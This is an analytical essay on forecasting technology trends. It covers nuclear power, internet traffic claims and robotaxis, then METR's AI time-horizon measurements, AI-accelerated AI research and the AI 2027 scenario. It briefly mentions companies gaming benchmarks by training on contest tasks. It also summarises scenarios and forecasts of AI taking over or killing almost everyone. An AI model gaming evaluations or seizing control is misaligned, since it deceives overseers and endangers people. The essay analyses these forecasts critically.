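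Perhaps forecasters were slow to adjust because they extrapolated from past trends. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, found that most methods did this in some form, and presumed that experts polled for a consensus had done the same. Averaging such forecasts doesn't provide an independent check on them. Lane preferred the lower, post-embargo estimates of total energy use, but still expected nuclear plants to make up half of all generating capacity by 2000.

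Plants that utilities had ordered during the boom kept opening, and the number of working reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991. In 1993 nuclear power supplied 21% of American electricity. That was a structural change, but it took two decades. American orders for new reactors fell much faster, from 41 in 1973 to 2 five years later.

### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998, a US Department of Commerce white paper reported an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim through another company's white paper to Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

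Accounts differ on what O'Dell meant. Odlyzko holds that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not traffic. In *off-topic*, a reply in the same discussion, Yu (2010) remembered the claim as being about UUNET's traffic over a limited period, and thought it unfair to assume that anyone had set out to mislead. On either account, other people applied a figure about one company to the whole internet.

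The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, had been estimating the actual growth rate of internet traffic with his colleague Kerry Coffman. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that traffic on the main American networks doubled about once a year in the early 1990s, doubled every three or four months for a short period in 1995 and 1996, and then returned to the earlier rate. Here, doubling once a year means annual growth of anywhere from 70% to 150%, a wide range because most carriers kept their statistics private.

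| Growth rate | Factor after one year | Factor after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.6 | about 310,000 |
| 200% a year (a consulting firm's estimate) | 3 | 243 |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 32 |
| 70% a year (low end of Odlyzko's range) | 1.7 | 14 |
| 10% a year (voice telephone calls) | 1.1 | 1.6 |

After five years, the popular claim implies almost 10,000 times as much traffic as yearly doubling, a difference far larger than the uncertainty in Odlyzko's own estimate.

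Anyone could have used public figures to test the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. The National Science Foundation paid for the American internet backbone until the end of 1994, when its records show about 15 terabytes of traffic a month. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from then until the end of 2000, each of 500 million users, a generous estimate, would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

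The claim survived partly because good data had disappeared. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted that there had been no real data since the public backbone closed in 1995. Traffic began its short spurt at that time, so the last growth rate many people heard about was the least typical one. Some smaller networks did publish figures. Traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network grew by a steady 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001. When the network tripled the capacity of that link in late 1998, traffic rose faster only briefly, so a lack of capacity had not been holding it back.

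Odlyzko's employer, AT&T, competed with UUNET's parent company, WorldCom, and had a reason to want lower estimates. But the Swiss figures did not come from AT&T, and J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, in a joint study that drew partly on his work, also estimated growth at close to 100% a year.

Coffman and Odlyzko published their first estimate in October 1998. Two years later, the head of Level 3, which was building a large fibre network, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and that this proved the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand. Carriers raised huge sums and laid far more fibre than they could use for years. Odlyzko thought the claim had "surely" helped to inflate the bubble in optical networking shares. The claim was only one cause among several, and accounting fraud was a more direct reason for WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002.

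Rejecting the claim did not justify assuming continuity, because even yearly doubling was unprecedented in communications. Odlyzko pointed out that at that rate, a 25-year contract for undersea cable capacity would be useful for only about three years. A telephone company that ignored the hype and planned for 10% annual growth would have underestimated traffic by a factor of 20 after five years. That error is far smaller than the one Level 3's rate implies, but still large enough to ruin a network plan.

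### Self-driving cars: false or late?

In December 2015, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have fully autonomous cars in about two years. In August 2016, Ford announced that it would build large numbers of driverless cars with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing by 2021. The next month, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

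By the end of 2021, people could hail a driverless car in part of the Phoenix area, where Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had opened its service to the public in October 2020. Lyft had sold its self-driving division by then, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed the company developing their self-driving system.

Waymo's service then grew quickly. The table takes one figure from NBC News, as quoted by Human Progress, one from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and the rest from Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

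| Date | Paid rides a week | Doubling time since the row above | Rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | – | – |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months | 17,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months | 23,000 |

The last column shows that the tenfold growth in less than two years was closer to linear than exponential. Waymo (2026) said in February that it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. Reaching that would mean adding about 55,000 weekly rides each month from March on, which would be an acceleration. This may be happening. In a September blog post, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) suggested a figure equal to about 920,000 rides a week, but only tentatively, because Waymo keeps its fleet sizes secret.

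Waymo's service covered 13 metropolitan areas by then, or 14 cities by another count (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October the company dropped the waiting lists in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Chinese companies also run driverless services.

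Driverless cars still do only a small share of all driving. Waymo (2026) counted 270 million driverless miles in total by September. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so they cover 270 million miles in less than an hour.

A different company fulfilled most of Ford's forecast about five years late, so the forecast was useless as a guide to a five-year plan. Zimmer's forecast has been false so far, because people still drive most Lyft passengers ten years later. Ford predicted only that a service would exist, while Zimmer predicted that it would also take over a market within the same five years.

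A careful forecaster could have checked how often a human had to take over from the software during tests on public roads, which California made companies report. Google's cars went about 1,200 miles between takeovers in the reporting year 2015 and about 5,100 in 2016. American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly every 500,000 miles. If the distance between takeovers had kept quadrupling every year, it would have reached 500,000 miles in early 2020, just when many people expected driverless cars. In 2017, however, it rose only to about 5,600 miles, and at that rate of growth it would have taken another half century to reach 500,000.

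These numbers are crude. Most takeovers would not have ended in a crash, so the comparison understates how close the cars were to human standards, and companies could choose easier or harder roads. Two or three annual figures are far too few to establish a growth rate. But the optimists had the same problem, and hardly any of them published a better measure.

Forecasters could also have worked out how long it takes to prove that a car is safe. American roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does better. They estimated that a hundred test cars driving around the clock would need more than twelve years. Waymo has argued mainly from injuries, which are much more common, so it can show a difference in fewer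 miles. It estimates that it has prevented 841 crashes with injuries.

### Three kinds of failure

The internet claim failed because of bad data. The trend existed only for a short period, and perhaps only on one company's network, so nothing that happened in 1998 broke it. This kind of error is the easiest to catch. A forecaster can ask who measured the growth, what they measured and over how long, and then extrapolate the rate until it reaches a physical limit, such as the speed of a modem.

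Nuclear power had reliable order figures, but its cost trend reversed. Growth made solar panels cheaper, which led to more growth. In contrast, experience with reactors revealed safety problems, and correcting them made later plants slower and more expensive to build. A forecaster should therefore check whether the next unit costs more or less as the total rises. For nuclear plants this evidence came late, because a utility learned the full cost of a reactor only years after ordering it, when dozens more were already on order. Utilities spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors they cancelled, and customers and taxpayers bore most of the loss.

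Self-driving cars did not arrive when predicted because the last stage of development was harder than the first. Engineers taught cars to handle ordinary traffic fairly quickly, but a car without a driver also has to cope with rare events, and each improvement makes the remaining failures rarer and harder to study. Average progress so far is a poor guide to future progress on such a problem. It is more useful to ask how far the system is from the standard it must meet, and whether the remaining work resembles the work already done. The work stays much the same when a developer installs more solar panels, but not when engineers prepare a driverless car for the last 1% of situations.

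A single case can combine these failures. The nuclear forecasters also underestimated the last stage when they scaled up from 255 MW, and their demand and cost forecasts failed separately. Building a thousand reactors required rapid demand growth, stable costs, quick licensing and willing lenders all at once. If each of these conditions had an independent 80% chance of lasting, the chance of all four lasting would have been only 41%.

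How a planner should respond to a failed forecast also depends on the kind of failure. There was no reason to keep waiting for internet traffic to double every 100 days. But a San Francisco taxi company that left self-driving cars out of a five-year plan written in 2021, because the predictions of 2016 had failed, would have been competing with them well before the plan ended.

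## AI capabilities since 2019

Forecasters of general-purpose AI models have a longer series to extrapolate than forecasters of self-driving cars, who had two or three yearly figures. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests such models, first published the series in March 2025, with data going back to 2019. The New York Times has compared METR's graph to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the graph also helped start a campaign to slow AI development. The series is a good test of whether a visible trend can speed up, because its growth rate depends heavily on which years one includes.

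### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires software engineers, machine-learning specialists and cybersecurity specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow result less weight than an ordinary average would.

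The model gets the same instructions and tools and attempts each task several times without help. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that best fit the curve to that model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

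The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The gap can be much wider. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. The human times come from people who are new to the task, which makes a model with a two-hour horizon closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the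 project.

### Three doubling times from one series

METR revised the series in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows the resulting doubling times and what each would mean if it continued.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
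|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold | about 630-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7-fold | about 16,000-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold | about 1.6 million-fold |

The best model in the revision, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Five years of growth would extend that to about 1.7 years of full-time human work at the slowest rate, 43 years at the middle rate, and more than 4,000 years at the fastest. No one could time a person on a task that long, so the measure would become unusable well before then.

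An analyst can test for a trend break here by fitting one straight line to the logarithms of all the horizons and another to those of the recent ones, then checking whether the slopes differ by more than chance would explain. On METR's old tasks, the result was unclear. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole series (confidence interval 162 to 223) and 165 days since 2023 (129 to 211). On the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (107 to 161), with an interval just below that for the whole series.

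The case for a break in the trend became much stronger when METR changed its tasks, although most of the models stayed the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure.

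The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting point. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 in March and November 2023 with nearly identical horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025. Measured from the March version to GPT-5, the doubling time is 148 days, but measured from the November version it is 109 days. METR fits its line to more than two points, but the revised series had only 11 models that were the best of their time.

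A short series is also more sensitive to a mistake in any one model's score. Suppose the trend line joins the first point to the last, and the last horizon is twice as long as it should be. Correcting that error removes one doubling. Seven years at 196 days per doubling contain 13 doublings, so the correction lengthens the doubling time only to about 212 days. Two years at 131 days contain fewer than six, so it lengthens the doubling time to 160 days, which cuts the five-year growth factor from 16,000 to about 2,700.

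Errors of that size are normal. METR (2026) reported in March that the confidence interval for a model's horizon often spans a factor of two in each direction. Estimates of the recent trend have shifted accordingly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for the two years combined, or 109 days on the old tasks.

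### How solid are the horizons?

Most of the uncertainty comes from having few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its model's score by training on such contests. The revision helped, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that when METR tested Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model solved so much of the set that the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

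METR also tested how much its choices affected the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed five long research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures on them make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

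The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the error would then grow with task length.

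Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found a different problem in October 2026. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's. It was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Increasing the length of tasks AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

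This could explain part of the apparent break, because the best models crossed the flat stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the following February. It can't explain the whole break, because the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, well above the flat stretch. That is nearly twice as fast as the long-run trend. Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale doesn't use human times, also found a speed-up beginning in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

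The future path of the trend is much less certain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits several shapes to the same horizons. A straight line on a logarithmic axis reaches one-month tasks in September 2028 and 125-year tasks in July 2032. A line that bends upward reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029, which is ten months and more than two and a half years earlier, respectively. The existing data gives little reason to prefer either shape.

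### The plateau that was due in 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the February 2026 paper that fits S-curves to METR's data, reached the opposite conclusion. Its simplest curve, a logistic, was steepest in June 2025. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point. The best models at that time had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes on the old tasks, so the curve implied a ceiling of very roughly 200 minutes.

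The fit looked excellent, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, but the paper acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, while these errors were calculated in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the few longest horizons. The data ended with a model from November 2025. By then METR had already measured a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a very wide confidence interval. Within weeks of the paper's release, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at several times the ceiling implied by the fit.

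In the paper's main model, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic abilities and one for reasoning, meaning the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. If three such components each grow by 10% a month, their product grows by 33%, and growth slows each time one of them levels off. By the paper's estimate, basic abilities passed their fastest growth in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026, with a plateau to follow.

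By November 2026, the time horizons of the best models were still doubling every few months, with no sign of a slowdown. That is evidence against the paper's predicted dates but hardly any against its proposed mechanism, because the paper allows exponential growth to continue for as long as new breakthroughs replace old ones. Its stated aim was to show how fragile forecasts from this data are, and the failure of its own curve is good evidence of that fragility.

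METR does not fit S-curves to its series because the data can't show where the ceiling is until growth visibly slows. The same problem made early forecasts of home solar panels unreliable.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours. It published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines public models on work relevant to AI research and concludes that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

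At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year and about 100,000-fold in five. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between January's figures of 131 and 89 days. Because the tasks have changed again, the comparison can't show whether growth sped up or slowed during 2026, but it does show that horizons have not gone back to doubling every seven months.

The new set also contains tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

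The likely reason is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that score well, which requires a quick and reliable score. Tests can provide one for code, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. The driverless-car forecasters went wrong by assuming that the remaining work resembled the work already done, and anyone who extrapolates from coding tasks to all office work makes a similar assumption.

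Companies' own data suggest a large gap between benchmark extrapolations and AI's performance in internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolations with figures published by OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model as of 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, compared with internal figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

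Naam estimated the "26.7 hours" by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale from Ho and colleagues, into time horizons. Some internal requests may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth were, even a perfect model could never reach 80%. A constant gap would matter less for forecasting than a growing one, since it would delay a given level of ability without changing the growth rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, it would be a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's trend to predict the effects on ordinary work.

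Direct trials have produced similar results. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### The Remote Labor Index

A second measure, the Remote Labor Index, does not use automatic marking. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

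As with solar power, the odds are the better guide. They rose 27-fold in a little over a year, from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, doubling every two and a half to three months. That is slightly faster than the growth in METR's horizons, and here people judge the work as a whole. Two points can't establish a trend, and the later figure comes from the company that sells the model. Even so, an October 2025 forecast that the percentage would stay the same would have been too low by a factor of 16 within about a year.

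The index and Epoch AI's trial measure different things, so their results can differ without conflicting. A model that matches a professional on four projects in ten still fails on most of them, and an employer would not keep someone with that record. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, whereas an employee has to work out much of what the employer wants.

### AI that speeds up AI research

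AI may have a faster feedback loop than solar power's loop between cost and demand, because AI research is largely work that models do best, such as writing code and running experiments. If better models help researchers build better models sooner, the growth rate can rise.

Outsiders had little evidence on this until 5 November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

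Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

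The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Unreleased internal models make a steady acceleration more plausible. Their absence from the public data may be one reason why METR's public time horizons show no clear speed-up over the same year.

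According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the central estimates, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its previous level.

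Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR identifies which findings depended on redacted material and adds that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. The study is stronger evidence than a company's claim about itself, but weaker than published data.

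Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress, and the company told investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The study's central figure of 1.7 is slightly below a doubling due to AI, but the uncertainty is far larger than the shortfall. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.

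### How far can the loop go?

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capability depends on computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth, and computing power still does, software has to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. If software used to contribute twice as much as computing power, its growth has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

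Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, tripling output then takes nine times the work, and doubling it takes four times. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

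The result of this calculation depends heavily on the square root. If researchers could do almost nothing more without extra computing power, no speed-up of their work would double progress. Kwa, another METR researcher, similarly points out that if coding used to take half of everyone's time and the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, even instantaneous coding could at most double output. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

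In a simplified model of the loop, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(u − d), where u is how strongly better AI speeds up research and d is how much harder each further improvement becomes. If u is larger than d, growth runs away, with each improvement shortening the doubling time. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If d is larger, growth slows, even if the early speed-up was large.

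Nobody has measured u and d well enough to say which is larger. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. That extrapolation assumes u stays larger than d. METR's estimate covers a single year, so a growth rate that doubles once and then holds steady would fit it about as well as one that keeps rising.

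## Whether AI changes society within five years

Even if AI models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, or faster, they won't change how people work or who governs them until people put them to use. Two publications from April 2025 disagree about how long that will take. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI surpasses people at every mental task by December 2027 and transforms the economy over the next two years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that the transformation would take decades.

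### The steps in AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. The progress multiplier is how many times faster the company improves its algorithms than its staff would without AI. At a multiplier of 4, it makes four weeks' worth of unaided progress in one week. The table takes its dates from the story and its multipliers from a summary by the AI Futures Project, which published the story.

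| Date in the story | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Work in teams, each managed by a human researcher | 3 |
| March 2027 | Match the best engineers at all coding, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| August 2027 | Do the same for all mental work in AI research | 25 |
| November 2027 | Far outclass the best human AI researchers | 250 |
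| December 2027 | Far outclass the best people at every mental task | 2,000 |

Most of the social change comes after that. In 2028 the AI takes over many people's jobs, and the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive regulations. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In one ending, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. In the other, a small committee keeps control of it and most people live well. In both endings, a five-year plan written in April 2025 would have been useless well before April 2030.

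### What the scenario extrapolates and what it assumes

The scenario's later predictions have less evidence behind them. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Their March 2027 date for a superhuman coder starts from METR's time horizons, which had been doubling about every four months since 2024. They assumed the doubling time would keep shrinking until AI could complete tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability, and guessed that such a system could do a software engineer's job.

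Kokotajlo and colleagues arrived at nine months from the coder to superintelligence by estimating how long people alone would need for each stage, then shortening that time by the help they expected from AI. Nobody has seen any of these stages, so both numbers are judgments. They think it plausible that the events of 2027 would happen up to five times slower or faster, which means that one year of the story could take five years.

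The scenario's robot economy is based only on analogies, with no trend to support it. American factories switched from cars to planes and tanks in the Second World War, and the scenario has superintelligent managers make a similar switch about five times as fast. A modern car factory also produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, which suggests that a robot economy might copy itself in about that time. The car factory comparison is weak because the factory assembles parts that other factories made from materials that other companies mined. A robot economy would have to copy those factories and mines too.

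The scenario's political assumptions matter even more for a planner. It assumes that officials accept the AI's advice, generals let it run weapons, investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and AI systems in government manage the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced. Any of these could happen, but nobody could predict them by extrapolating a trend.

Such detail makes a forecast easier to check but less likely to come true, as Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). According to a note added to the scenario in November 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI when the scenario was published. The authors' medians, the dates by which they thought human-level AI was as likely as not to arrive, ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing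 AI 2027*, by another of the scenario's authors, called the story roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning about four in five outcomes would be slower.

### How the forecast moved

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace over the first nine months. In the scenario, scores on a standard coding test rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the forecasting model, or 0.66 times the pace in the scenario's accompanying graph, which contained an error.

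An average of such different things can mislead. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's boost to research had reached only 17% of what they had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. The criticism is fair, because the boost to research drives everything in the story after 2026. A reply noted that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

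By August 2026 the estimate of the overall pace had risen to 70–90%, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The worst errors were in the social and political predictions. A survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had not risen as predicted. The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", described the Chinese government nationalising AI research and pooling the country's computing power, but there was no sign that this had happened.

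The table shows how the dates moved, though its rows are only roughly comparable because the milestones differ. The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | Medians from 2028 to 2035 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
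| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all six authors) |

METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the last change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that Anthropic is five months ahead of the story if AI alone has raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would exist before 2028, though employers might take much longer to use it.

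Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027, but its record is poor. In August, even its most aggressive settings had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. To update the model, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This is reasonable if the model was right and something unlikely happened, but not if the model was wrong. They could not establish why it had missed. Several of the simpler methods also use Anthropic's data about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

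These newer dates all depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, though Lifland and colleagues are themselves calling for a pause.

### If the speed-up compounds

Cotra uses METR's study to infer a roughly tenfold speed-up of Anthropic's researchers, and compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring more people could probably never achieve this speed-up, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one.

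AI's contribution has to keep increasing to hold the new pace, because the easy improvements run out sooner and the human workforce grows no faster than before. If AI's contribution increases faster than needed to hold that pace, the pace rises again.

A few invented rates show how much depends on the degree to which progress speeds up further progress. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again with each additional year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The next old year's worth would take six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the entire endless series would fit into a single year. If each old year's worth added only 10% to the pace, the coming year would contain 2.1 old years of progress, compared with 2.0 at a steady doubled pace. Planners would quickly find out whether they were in the first case, but it could take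 them years to tell the 10% case from the steady one.

Other forecasters also changed their minds in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

### The case for slow diffusion

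Narayanan and Kapoor start from how earlier technologies spread. In Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, a technology passes through four stages:

- invention of new methods and capabilities, such as large language models
- products, such as a code editor with AI built in
- early adoption, as when individuals build simple apps with AI
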